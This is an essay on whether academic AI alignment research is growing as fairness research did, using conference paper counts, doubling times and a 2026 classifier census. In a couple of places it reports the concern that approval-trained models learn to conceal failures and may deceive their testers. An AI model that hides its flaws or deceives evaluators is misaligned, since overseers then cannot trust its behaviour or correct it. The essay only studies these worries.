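# Is academic AI alignment research growing the way fairness research did?

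## What the fairness precedent predicts

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Some machine learning researchers work on fairness, which means detecting, defining and trying to reduce unjust differences in how these systems treat people or groups. A typical case is a lending model that rejects reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. Other researchers work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend.

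Fairness research went from a few papers a year to an established subfield within about a decade. Some people who think about the risks of AI have since pointed to it when asking whether mainstream researchers would ever take alignment seriously. The fairness precedent is the argument that alignment will enter academic machine learning roughly as fairness did. If it holds, people who aren't especially worried about an AI catastrophe will do much of the alignment research, and those who are can work on whatever universities leave out.

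### What the terms cover

"Alignment" is a loosely used term. In *Who understands alignment anyway*, a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, Jessica (2024) described its usual meaning among machine-learning researchers as matching models to human values and preferences, so as to avoid harms ranging from the mundane to the catastrophic. Jessica also noted complaints that the term is nebulous, some of them from researchers who study how people interact with technology. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who writes about extinction risk, defined it more narrowly in a 2020 overview of research areas. He wrote that alignment usually means getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Trying and succeeding differ because a system can try and still fail through incompetence.

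Critch distinguished alignment from AI safety, which he defined as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any kind, including those from self-driving cars. The distinction matters here because the available studies mostly count safety papers. That category includes alignment but also interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model), misuse and evaluation, and each study defines it differently. The number of safety papers can therefore grow even if the number of alignment papers doesn't. Counts of ethics papers pose the same problem for measuring fairness research, because they also include work on privacy and accountability.

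Conference papers matter most for such counts because in machine learning, unlike in many sciences, they are the finished publications rather than previews of journal articles. Researchers submit full papers by a yearly deadline, and several other researchers review each one. Doctoral students build their careers on accepted papers. The three largest general machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If a topic appears there regularly, a student can work on it without leaving the mainstream. These conferences have grown a great deal, so a topic's share of all papers accepted there in a given year is a fairer measure than its number of papers.

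### Shah's argument: researchers respond to visible problems

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, used fairness as a precedent in August 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) gives his extremely rough estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually, so that small failures would come before enormous ones and researchers could learn from them and fix the causes.

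Shah knew that others would disagree with him because they expected developers to make a superficial fix, redeploy the system and hope it worked. In reply he pointed to fairness, saying that someone noticed AI systems were not particularly fair, and "now there's just a ton of research into fairness." He conceded that nobody had stopped deploying AI because of this, but he thought that was the right decision for society, since the systems' benefits outweighed the harm from their unfairness while people worked on fixing it.

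The fairness example supports only part of Shah's argument, which depends on researchers solving the problems they notice. A large literature shows only that they study them. That weaker claim is enough for a forecast about universities, and it can be checked by counting papers. Shah also said that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind, which makes fairness a fitting case to examine.

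Rohin Shah discussed the argument at greater length in 2020, when he summarised the interview in his Alignment Newsletter alongside conversations with three other optimists, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave. The four agreed that the existing machine-learning community would try to fix the problem once there was more evidence of it. Gleave thought researchers were holding off because the work seemed premature, and said he would worry less if more of them took it up spontaneously.

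A reader of the newsletter pressed Shah on the worry about patching, asking whether safety might follow the same path as image generation. Researchers had long scored image models by likelihood, roughly the probability that a model assigns to real images. Then a new family of models (generative adversarial networks) produced much more convincing images, and the field moved to other scores, even though the new models failed to produce whole classes of image. The reader argued that later repairs were mostly hacks that did not close the gap in likelihood.

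Shah answered that researchers settle for hacks where little depends on the result, and that people who want good-looking pictures may be right not to care about likelihood. He argued that whether people ignore a problem depends on how bad it would be if real and how compelling the evidence for it is. In his view, nobody thinks fairness is solved, but people keep deploying unfair systems because they judge the harm smaller than the benefit. He thought long-term alignment problems, by contrast, could do very great harm but that the evidence for them was still thin, so stronger evidence would make people take them seriously. On this reasoning, the response to fairness is something like a lower bound on the response alignment should eventually draw.

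Donald Hobson, another participant in the thread, doubted that more evidence would lead people to respond. He wrote that people who ignore the present evidence will ignore the next piece too, and that each new piece will convert only a few more. Shah replied that good evidence did not yet exist, so he could infer little from people's present indifference about how they would react to it later.

A more awkward objection, from a 2022 discussion among alignment researchers, is that the evidence might never become plain. One participant argued that developers have an economic reason to remove the failures customers can see, and that training a model on human approval teaches it to conceal the rest. The opposing view was that ordinary use would expose at least slight misalignment, much as using social media had taught people that a feed tuned for clicks does not serve them well.

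Later testimony favours Shah on the narrow question of whether the field noticed. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, credits large language models with showing the whole AI community that long-standing safety concerns were real and practically significant. Its next instalment describes alignment going, within a few years, from a problem most people dismissed to one "universally accepted" as a core technical problem. In between, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. This is one participant's recollection, and "universally accepted" is a strong phrase. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, the acceptance was also limited, since the default attitude became that alignment is a real problem but not an existential risk.

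### Critch's scores: how quickly neglect fell

Critch's 2020 overview comes closest to giving a growth curve for fairness research. He scored research areas by how neglected they were, and gave fairness in machine learning 7 out of 10 for 2015, 3 out of 10 for 2020 and a projected 2 out of 10 for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. He wrote that there was a lot of excitement about fairness by 2020, and he expected it to keep growing.

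The neglect score falls by four points in five years and then by one point in ten (0.8 points a year, then 0.1). This suggests that the field grows steeply and then levels off, but the inference is shaky for two reasons. First, neglect is a judgement of how much attention a subject gets compared with how much it deserves, so the score can stop falling while the number of papers keeps growing. Second, the scale ends at zero, so the score has to level off eventually, since a field already at 3 cannot drop another four points.

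Critch also proposed a different cause of growth from Shah's. He wrote of "governance demands", social and political pressure for technology to produce or avoid certain effects on society. When computer scientists publish workable methods, companies find it harder to claim that meeting a demand is technically impossible, and lawmakers find it easier to insist on it. He saw fairness research as a response to an existing demand. On Critch's account, academic interest in alignment should follow public and political pressure, whereas on Shah's it should follow failures that researchers can observe. Both the pressure and the observable failures have increased since 2022, so it will be hard to tell from the timing of growth which account is right.

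Critch expected alignment research to take off in the 2020s and 2030s, and he based this on having foreseen the rise of deep learning in 2011. He never offered the fairness scores as a forecast for alignment, which has no row of its own in his table. The growth he expected worried him because he thought progress in alignment would speed the release of powerful systems and leave less time for international agreements.

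### The 2022 exchange: agreement or settled practice

The figure of five years comes from the same 2022 discussion as the argument about concealed failures. One commenter had urged starting safety research early, partly because some ideas, such as evolution and plate tectonics, need decades to win acceptance. Another replied with a counterexample heard from someone in AI policy. Bias in machine learning was already close to a consensus issue in both the research field and policy, and getting there had taken, at a guess, about five years.

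The commenter who had raised plate tectonics agreed that not every correct idea takes decades, but denied that bias was a good model for safety. The commenter argued that people feel good about discovering and fighting bias, particularly in universities and technology firms, which lean left, so the cause had a head start. More importantly, the commenter thought the target should be the standard of bridge safety, rather than wide agreement that a problem matters. Bridge engineers have established practices that everyone accepts and follows and that the law requires. By that standard, bias was "still a big mess" after five years.

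The reply's evidence of the mess was that people still cited a well-known ProPublica report as a prime example of bias despite a related impossibility theorem. In 2016, ProPublica examined software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. The theorem limits what such software can achieve, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how. Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In each group, 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 60% of all reoffenders. The tool treats the groups alike in those two respects.

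- In a group where 500 people reoffend, the tool catches 300 of them and must flag 500 people in all. That leaves 200 wrongly flagged out of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40%.
- In a group where 300 reoffend, it catches 180 and flags 300. The wrongly flagged number 120 out of 700, or 17%.

In general, write p for the proportion of a group that reoffends, v for the proportion of flagged people who reoffend and c for the proportion of reoffenders caught. The rate of wrongful flags among people who do not reoffend is then

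c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If v and c are equal across groups and p is not, the wrongful-flag rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrongful flags or catches nobody. Redesigning the software cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which equality matters more. That is a moral and political choice, and a field can keep arguing about it long after agreeing that bias is a problem.

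In a further reply, the respondent agreed that bias researchers had taken on too hard a problem. They were in effect asking algorithms to remedy injustice in general, and so had run into questions that philosophy never settled. But the respondent added that within five years, scholars from the field had taken positions throughout a presidential administration. The two sides were judging the field by different measures, and they hardly disagreed about whether it had won recognition and jobs, which is the measure relevant to universities.

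### Lang's forecast for universities

Leon Lang, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, made the most direct forecast about academia. Lang wrote in 2023 that public interest in AI safety would bring in researchers and money, and that safety research in universities would gain more than safety research outside them. Lang reasoned that most people who might want to do this research are already in academia, and that funders tend to support academic research because most of the talent is there and because doing so is normal. Lang was less sure that universities would outgrow the companies. The evidence came from Lang's own university, where one faculty member wanted to design a course that would include scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided), and at least four others had begun to inform themselves.

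Lang's argument does not use the fairness precedent, and it concerns a different quantity. Lang forecast academia's share of all safety research, whereas the precedent is about alignment's share of all academic machine learning. Either share could rise without the other. A few dozen new university groups could produce more safety research than the small non-profit sector and still account for very few of the thousands of papers at NeurIPS.

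### A forecast about rate

None of these writers used fairness research to make a numerical forecast of alignment's growth. The forecast that alignment will go from marginal to established in about five years is therefore a reconstruction, but it stays close to what the 2022 commenter wrote. The commenter guessed that bias took about that long to make the same shift, and offered the guess to counter the idea that safety would need decades. Critch's scores for 2015 and 2020 happen to span the same interval.

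Testing the prediction requires a year zero, the year from which a field's growth counts, so that fairness and alignment can be compared at the same age. If year zero is 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the five years end in 2027. They have already ended if the count starts earlier, when AI safety was first becoming a research area within machine learning. Because this choice can determine whether the prediction appears to hold, it should be based on something other than the result, such as the first year in which the topic appears regularly at the main conferences.

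"Established" is better defined by the share of papers that fairness had reached at the same age than by the bridge-building standard, which fairness itself had not met after five years. Growth towards that share is easiest to compare as a doubling time, or how long a share takes to double at its current growth rate. If a share rises from s₀ to s₁ over t years, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(s₁/s₀). For example, a hypothetical topic that climbs from 0.5% to 4% of papers in five years has doubled three times, once every 20 months.

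The forecast fails if alignment's share of conference papers in 2027 is close to its 2022 share, or well below the share fairness had at the same age. More alignment papers would not be enough if the conferences grew just as fast. If alignment grew much faster than fairness did, that would also count against the precedent as a guide to speed, although it would fit Shah's belief that more serious problems draw a stronger response.

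### A forecast about shape

The pattern of a slow start, a steep rise and then a plateau is also a reconstruction, and it relies on Critch's three scores more than they justify. A plateau here means a period in which a topic's share stops rising, even if its number of papers still increases. Critch's expectation that fairness would keep growing is compatible with a plateau but does not imply one.

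The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic, in which the share at time t is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))). L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the midpoint, where growth in percentage points is fastest. Well before the midpoint, the formula is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so data from a field's early years are of very little use for estimating the ceiling. For example, growth in a field's fourth year is consistent with either a plateau or further growth in its tenth.

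A sudden jump in alignment's share with no slow start would still count against the forecast early on. So would a peak followed by a fall within a few years, which would look more like a fashion than a subfield. Later, the clearest evidence against it would be a share that keeps rising well past the age at which fairness levelled off.

The slow start is the part of the precedent most sensitive to history. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that modern alignment grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and that a handful of established academics brought the discussion to mainstream machine-learning researchers over the next decade or so. Much of alignment's slow start may therefore have happened outside the conferences. Counts of accepted papers would not include it, so the rise would look more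 abrupt than it was.

### A forecast about focus

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning went into criteria that can be written as equations, like the error rates in the reoffending example, and into methods for meeting them. This focus has drawn steady criticism from outside computing, and *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys objections to technical fairness fixes from philosophy, law, anthropology, feminist studies and other disciplines. If alignment research follows the same pattern, academics will concentrate on the problems that are easiest to formalise and publish.

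Readers of Lang's post made nearly the same forecast about academic safety research, though they did not derive it from fairness. One expected universities to have more appetite for adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone tampers with its input) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what computation a model performs internally) than for alignment itself. Another explained that students and their supervisors want papers in established venues, where theory about extinction is hard to publish, so work on nearer problems would get done first. This reader thought it unlikely that anyone would fund research on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the implicit interests of all humans. Someone objected that getting such agents to reliably do what their trainers want would already be a huge win.

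The 2020 newsletter gives a reason to think alignment is especially exposed to this pull. Christiano thought that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or found to be provably impossible. Shah agreed, but did not think AI risk was a clean problem, because nobody could state it formally without relying on intuitive notions such as "trying to do something". Researchers who need a publishable result will look for parts of the problem that can be stated formally, which may not be the parts that matter most.

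For a fair test, "easy to formalise" has to be defined before anyone sorts the papers, for example as work whose success another team could check with an agreed score or a proof. The forecast fails if a large share of the new papers deal with questions that lack such a check, like whether a model that behaves well under testing is deceiving its testers. If company laboratories, whose researchers depend less on conference acceptances, work on the same mix of problems as universities, then the pressure to publish is probably not the cause of that mix. Each paper also has to be sorted by the state of the field when it appeared, since a problem with no agreed measure in 2022 may have had several benchmarks by 2026.

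## How fast fairness research grew

No consistent yearly count covers fairness research from its first papers to the present. Several partial counts agree fairly well on when the growth started, but much less well on how fast it was.

### Counts, shares and doubling times

The number of papers on a topic at a conference (n) equals the number of papers the conference accepts (N) multiplied by the topic's share of them (s):

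n = N × s.

The doubling-time formula for shares also applies to counts. A quantity that grows by a factor G over T years has a doubling time of

D = T / log₂(G).

The two formulas can be combined. The growth factor of n is the growth factor of N times that of s, so their logarithms add, and dividing by T gives a relation between the three doubling times:

1/D(n) = 1/D(N) + 1/D(s).

If a topic's papers double every two years and the conference's total doubles every three, the topic's share doubles every six years, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A field's share of machine learning research can therefore grow quite slowly even when the field seems to be growing very fast to the people in it, who see more papers than they can read.

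### Fairness papers at NeurIPS, 2015 to 2022

The most useful yearly series comes from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), part of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, and covers only the NeurIPS conference. According to Ngo and Sakhaee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, a paper was counted if the main conference track accepted it and its title mentioned fairness or bias, or if a fairness-related workshop accepted it. Workshops are smaller, single-theme meetings held alongside the main conference, and they are usually easier to get into.

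| Year | Main track | Workshops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | no split | no split | 2 |
| 2016 | no split | no split | 4 |
| 2017 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 2018 | 16 | 109 | 125 |
| 2019 | 36 | 78 | 114 |
| 2020 | 36 | 113 | 149 |
| 2021 | 50 | 118 | 168 |
| 2022 | 71 | 310 | 381 |

The main-track count grew by a factor of 7.1 from 2017 to 2022, doubling about every 21 months. Fitting an exponential curve to all six main-track counts, instead of using only the first and last, gives a doubling time of 22 months.

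The total grew much less evenly than the main track. It rose from 2 to 34 between 2015 and 2017, doubling every six months. From 2018 to 2021 it rose only from 125 to 168, a pace at which doubling would take seven years, and then it more than doubled in a single year. Most of this unevenness comes from the workshops. The number of workshop papers depends on how many fairness-themed workshops the conference hosts, and one popular workshop can add dozens. The AI Index gave the same explanation for a fall in workshop papers on interpretability in 2022. The drop in workshop papers from 109 to 78 in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that interest fell, and the jump to 310 is weak evidence that it tripled. The main track is a better guide to the rate of growth, though the workshops are more useful as an early sign of interest in the subject.

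*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, a literature review from 2021, went through 5,060 NeurIPS articles from 2017 to 2020. Judging by titles, 98 main-track papers in those years were about fairness, or 1.9% of that total, even though insiders were already calling the topic a major subfield.

The pooled figure doesn't show any change within the four years. NeurIPS was growing, so its total was below the four-year average of 1,265 in 2017 and above it in 2020. The fairness share was therefore above 0.8% in 2017 and below 2.9% in 2020, but these bounds are too loose to give a growth rate. The rate depends on how fast the conference itself grew. If the main track tripled between 2017 and 2022, the fairness share grew by a factor of 2.4 and doubled about every four years. If it quadrupled, the share grew by a factor of 1.8 and doubled about every six years. On either assumption, much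 of the growth in fairness papers came from the growth of machine learning as a whole.

### The take-off between 2016 and 2018

The best-known description of the growth is by two fairness researchers, Chouldechova and Roth (2018). They wrote that in the previous two years the subject had gone from a niche with "a trickle of papers produced every year" to a major subfield of machine learning with its own archival conference. Their paper, *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, reported on a meeting of about 50 experts in Philadelphia in March 2018.

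The NeurIPS figures support their timing. The total grew 31-fold, from 4 papers in 2016 to 125 in 2018. But 109 of those 125 were workshop papers, and only 16 were in the main track of NeurIPS, the largest general conference. The "major subfield" of 2018 consisted largely of workshops and a new conference. The main-track count more than doubled in 2019. Chouldechova shared one of the new conference's first paper awards and later co-chaired its programme, which put her in a good position to see the growth but may also have inclined her to overrate it.

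Chouldechova and Roth's two years covered a burst of academic work, whereas the five years that a commenter guessed in the 2022 exchange about bias and plate tectonics was the time needed to reach near-consensus in both research and policy. Even after the burst, Chouldechova and Roth described understanding of the basic questions, including what fairness should mean, as still in its infancy.

Other surveys date the take-off to about the same time. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, collected 1,570 papers from computer science and law and described a movement that began slowly about 15 years earlier. They found a notable rise in papers on criminal risk assessment after ProPublica's 2016 article on COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Papers on employment became more common after 2018 reports that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men.

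In software engineering, 152 of the papers surveyed in *Software Fairness* (2022), or 93%, date from 2017 or later. A smaller review of 97 studies, *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023), places the turning point in 2018. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) shows a somewhat earlier rise, starting in 2015, but it tracks ethics-related words in the titles of conference papers, which is a broader category than fairness.

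These surveys share a weakness because they relied on searches for phrases such as "algorithmic fairness", and researchers in a new field take time to agree on terms. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, complained that rapid growth had produced "wildly inconsistent motivations, terminology, and notation". A search based on the vocabulary of 2020 could easily miss a 2010 paper on discrimination in data mining. Missing such papers would make early research look scarcer, and later growth steeper, than it was.

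The bursts of work after COMPAS and the Amazon story fit Rohin Shah's view that researchers respond to failures they can see, but directly account for only a small part of the literature. Lenders and Oloo found that only 12% of papers in 2016 and 28% in 2023 focused on a particular area of application, such as criminal justice or health. Most of the rest dealt with fairness in general.

COMPAS also contributed indirectly by giving researchers data to test their methods on, which made many fairness papers easier to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) covers 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven conferences and a collection of workshops. The COMPAS data appeared in 81 of them, about one in seven. Only Adult, drawn from the 1994 US census survey, appeared in more, with 118. A researcher with a new method for equalising error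 rates could try it on COMPAS without knowing much about courts, and Lenders and Oloo did not count such papers as work on criminal justice.

### Papers at the dedicated conference

The field's main dedicated conference began in 2018 as FAT*, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and was renamed FAccT after its 2020 meeting. Its paper counts should be kept separate from those for NeurIPS, because the number of papers a dedicated conference accepts depends on its space, reviewers and organizers' ambitions as well as on the size of the field. FAccT also accepts work on accountability and transparency, so its papers are counted here as ethics papers.

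In a press release before its first meeting in 2018, ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees. The 2019 programme had 41 papers, according to Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability and transparency*. The call for papers for the third meeting, ACM FAT*'s *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, gives a 25% acceptance rate for both earlier years. These figures imply about 68 submissions in 2018 and 164 in 2019, a 2.4-fold increase.

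The numbers for 2020 and 2021 have to be pieced together. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found 224 papers in the proceedings from 2018 to 2021, of which 186 were full-length articles and the rest extended abstracts. Subtracting the 17 and 41 papers of the first two years leaves 128 full-length articles for 2020 and 2021 together, an average of 64 a year. The literature review that supplied the NeurIPS total also lists 127 FAccT items up to the end of 2020. Combined with the counts above, this implies between 31 and 69 full papers in 2020 and between 59 and 97 in 2021. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) found that FAccT grew every year from 2018 to 2021, while its smaller sister conference, AIES, fluctuated. Submission totals for 2020 and 2021 cannot be worked out because the acceptance rates are missing.

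The AI Index's larger figures for FAccT are probably misleading. Its chart is labelled as the number of accepted submissions by affiliation, with totals of 71, 166, 244 and 302 for 2018 to 2021 and 772 for 2022, and its text describes a tenfold increase since 2018. But the conference announced only 17 papers in 2018, and the chart's totals for 2018 to 2021 add up to 783, while the proceedings contain 224 papers. The chart appears to count authors' affiliations, so a paper by four people can count four times. Ngo and Sakhaee's commentary on the earlier edition supports this reading, since it discusses how many authors listed an industry affiliation. The chart's growth from 2018 to 2019 (a factor of 2.3) is close to the growth in papers, but its totals are far too high to be paper counts, and its later growth may partly reflect longer author lists.

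The conference's organisers seem to have enlarged the programme roughly in step with demand. The programme committee grew from 46 researchers in 2018 to 122 in 2019, and by 2025 the conference needed almost 700 reviewers. If the organisers had been short of places, the acceptance rate should have fallen as submissions rose, but it hardly changed. ACM FAccT (2025) reported accepting 218 of 812 submissions, or 26.8%, compared with 24.1% of 725 the year before.

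That makes acceptances a better indicator of demand than they might have been, but demand for a conference is not the same as the size of a field. FAT* 2020 had five submission tracks, including law, education, and the social sciences and humanities, and the 2025 organisers broadened the range of topics again. Each expansion brings in papers that would previously have gone elsewhere. A dedicated conference can also draw fairness papers away from NeurIPS, and if it does, the NeurIPS share understates how well the field is doing. The AI Index similarly notes that workshop topics often move to the main track or to more specialised conferences as they become mainstream.

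### Choosing year zero

Fairness research has at least three plausible starting dates. The first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning took place at NeurIPS in 2014, according to both Ngo and Sakhaee and Fabris and colleagues. According to the January 2018 press release, however, the workshop had run for more than four years, which would put its start slightly earlier. The COMPAS controversy began in 2016, and the first dedicated conference met in February 2018.

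The table gives the number of NeurIPS papers at ages two, four and six for each choice. The larger number in each cell includes workshop papers.

| Year zero | Age two | Age four | Age six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, first workshop | 4 in all (2016) | 16 main track, 125 in all (2018) | 36 main track, 149 in all (2020) |
| 2016, COMPAS | 16 main track, 125 in all (2018) | 36 main track, 149 in all (2020) | 71 main track, 381 in all (2022) |
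| 2018, first conference | 36 main track, 149 in all (2020) | 71 main track, 381 in all (2022) | beyond the series (2024) |

How another topic compares with fairness at the same age depends on which year is chosen as the start of fairness research. A topic with 40 main-track papers at age four would be far ahead of fairness if fairness began in 2014, about level if it began in 2016, and far behind if it began in 2018.

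The choice of starting year has an even larger effect on the speed of growth. Between ages two and four, the total including workshops had a doubling time of five months if the count starts in 2014, almost eight years if it starts in 2016, and 18 months if it starts in 2018. The main track's doubling time varies much less, from about 21 months with the 2016 start to 25 months with the 2018 start. The 2014 start cannot be checked for the main track because the AI Index's chart has no separate main-track figure for 2016. A claim that alignment is growing faster or slower than fairness did is worth little unless it specifies both the starting year and the kind of paper.

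Each starting point is defensible if the other field starts from the same kind of event. If fairness starts with its first workshop at a main conference, alignment should start with its own. If alignment starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the nearest match for fairness is the reporting on COMPAS in 2016, since both were public events that brought a research question to people outside the field. The match is imperfect because COMPAS became famous for a harm that journalists documented and ChatGPT for being a product people wanted to use. This comparison is still better than comparing alignment's growth since ChatGPT with fairness's growth since a workshop that few people outside the subject noticed.

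Another, much older candidate is research on the fairness of educational tests, which psychologists who design the tests have done since the 1960s, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. In 1973 one of these psychologists, Nancy Cole, introduced the equivalent of "equality of opportunity", a criterion that machine-learning researchers proposed in 2016. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) quotes her later judgment that the "spurt of research" that began in the late 1960s was ultimately disappointing because it produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test was fair.

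Dating fairness research from the 1960s would make its growth look misleadingly slow. It seems more sensible to measure a field's age from the start of one episode of growth within one discipline, even if the ideas may be decades older. The same has to apply to alignment, which people discussed outside machine learning for years before the main conferences took it up. Cole's experience is also a reason for caution about using fairness as a precedent, because the growth in question was a second wave that came after the first had faded.

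### How uncertain the yardstick is

The main-track doubling time of 21 months is based on small counts, especially the ten papers from 2017. If a few borderline papers had gone the other way that year, the doubling time would be noticeably different. A rough estimate of the uncertainty assumes that each count varies by chance by about its square root, so 10 could as easily have been 7 or 13. This gives a 95% range of about 16 to 32 months for the doubling time, which doesn't account for mistakes in deciding what a fairness paper is.

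Those mistakes could be large. "Bias" is an ordinary technical word in statistics, where it has nothing to do with injustice. Lenders and Oloo dropped the phrase "bias in Machine Learning" from their search because it brought in too many irrelevant papers. Fabris and colleagues kept the word but had two people check the results by hand and remove irrelevant papers, such as one on correcting for people's poses in photographs. The AI Index counts main-track papers with "bias" in the title, and its description of the method doesn't mention a manual check. A title search also misses any fairness paper whose title uses neither word.

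Different counting rules can produce very different totals. Up to 2020, the AI Index found 428 fairness papers at NeurIPS alone, including its workshops. Fabris and colleagues found 558 across seven conferences, including FAccT, and more than twenty workshops, over a period half a year longer. NeurIPS is unlikely to have had three quarters of the field. The AI Index probably counted every paper at a fairness-themed workshop, whatever its title, while Fabris and colleagues counted only papers whose titles matched their list.

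A constant error of this kind distorts a growth rate less than a level. If a title search always finds half of the fairness papers, it gives the right doubling time but half the true share. The 1.9% share is therefore the less reliable of the two main figures, and probably the one most likely to be misused. A study that classifies papers by their abstracts will tend to find more papers on a topic than a search for two words in titles. If such a study put alignment at 4% of a conference's papers, that would not establish that alignment had reached twice the share fairness had at the same age, because part of the gap could come from the method. Comparing levels fairly would require applying one classifier to both topics at the same conferences, going back to at least 2014.

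## How fast safety papers have grown since 2022

A 2026 census of the 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 comes closest so far to using one classifier for both fairness and alignment. It starts too late to show the early years of fairness research, but it covers nearly all of the growth of alignment research at these conferences. It counts all safety papers, not only those on alignment.

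### How the census works

The makers of the census had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, which here means research on the most capable models and on misalignment (systems pursuing something their developers did not intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
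- general capabilities, which takes in everything else

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale.

Reading abstracts avoids some of the mistakes of a title search. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences because "alignment" can refer to lining up images as well as to human values, and a keyword search cannot separate the two uses. Some papers are still hard to classify from their abstracts. A paper about a chatbot that insults one ethnic group could go under safety or ethics. A paper about a chatbot that makes things up goes under truthfulness, even if its authors consider honesty part of alignment. The census team concedes that these categories are not sharply separated. They published their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can dispute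 the choices, but they report no error rate.

The census leaves out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Its makers therefore present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, rather than of the field's size. That suits the comparison with fairness research, which is about the mainstream. The makers also did not score papers for relevance to extinction risk, because they found that language models judge this poorly, so a narrow paper only slightly relevant to the dangers of advanced AI counts as much as one that addresses them directly.

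| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

### Fifteen times as many papers in three years

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose from 48 to 744, a factor of 15.5, doubling about every nine months. The total number of papers accepted at the conferences also rose, by a factor of 2.45. Safety's share therefore rose from 0.96% to 6.1%, a factor of 6.3, doubling about every 13 and a half months.

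If safety papers had kept their 2022 share, the three conferences would have accepted about 118 of them in 2025, but they accepted six times that many. Easier reviewing is unlikely to explain the rise, since acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout.

The nine-month doubling time does not depend much on starting in 2022. With 2025 as the last year, it is between 8 and 12 months for every starting year from 2019 to 2024. Chance also has little effect, since the same rough method used for fairness gives a 95% range of 8 to 10 months for the doubling time of the count and 12 to 16 months for that of the share.

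The 2026 row is harder to use because it lacks NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. This year's NeurIPS meeting is scheduled for 6 to 12 December. The conference's October newsletter gives the number of accepted tutorials and journal papers, but no total for the main track (NeurIPS, 2026).

NeurIPS is unlikely to change the 8.3% share much, however, because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers so far. By Silva's count, NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025. If it accepts the same number this year and 6% to 10% of them are about safety, the combined share for 2026 would be between 7.6% and 8.9%, with roughly 1,300 to 1,500 safety papers in all. The doubling time since 2022 would be about ten months.

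### How wrong the count could be

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, which bias the growth rate in opposite directions. If it wrongly labels a fixed proportion of ordinary papers as safety, growth looks slower than it was, because these errors inflate the count most in the early years, when real safety papers were rare. In 2019, the classifier labeled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were errors, the error rate would be a third of one percent. At that rate, about 17 of the 48 papers labeled as safety in 2022 would be errors, and the true growth from 2022 to 2025 would be about 22-fold instead of 15.5-fold.

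Missed papers are the greater worry, since the field's vocabulary has changed, as it did in fairness research. But for safety papers to have doubled only every 21 months, as fairness papers did in the main track of NeurIPS, the 2022 count would have to be about 227. The model would have had to miss nearly four in five safety papers that year and none in 2025.

The meaning of the label may also have changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kind of answers people rate highly, began as alignment research and is now a standard step in building chatbots. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, preprints on the technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the technique had stopped being a safety topic. Some papers that the census puts under alignment training may be ordinary product engineering.

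The relabelling of one popular technique could account for part of the rise in safety papers, but not for most of it. The census has 457 papers on alignment training across all eight years. Even if none of them belonged in a count of safety papers and all of them had appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 287 safety papers in 2025. That is still six times the 2022 figure, with a doubling time of 14 months.

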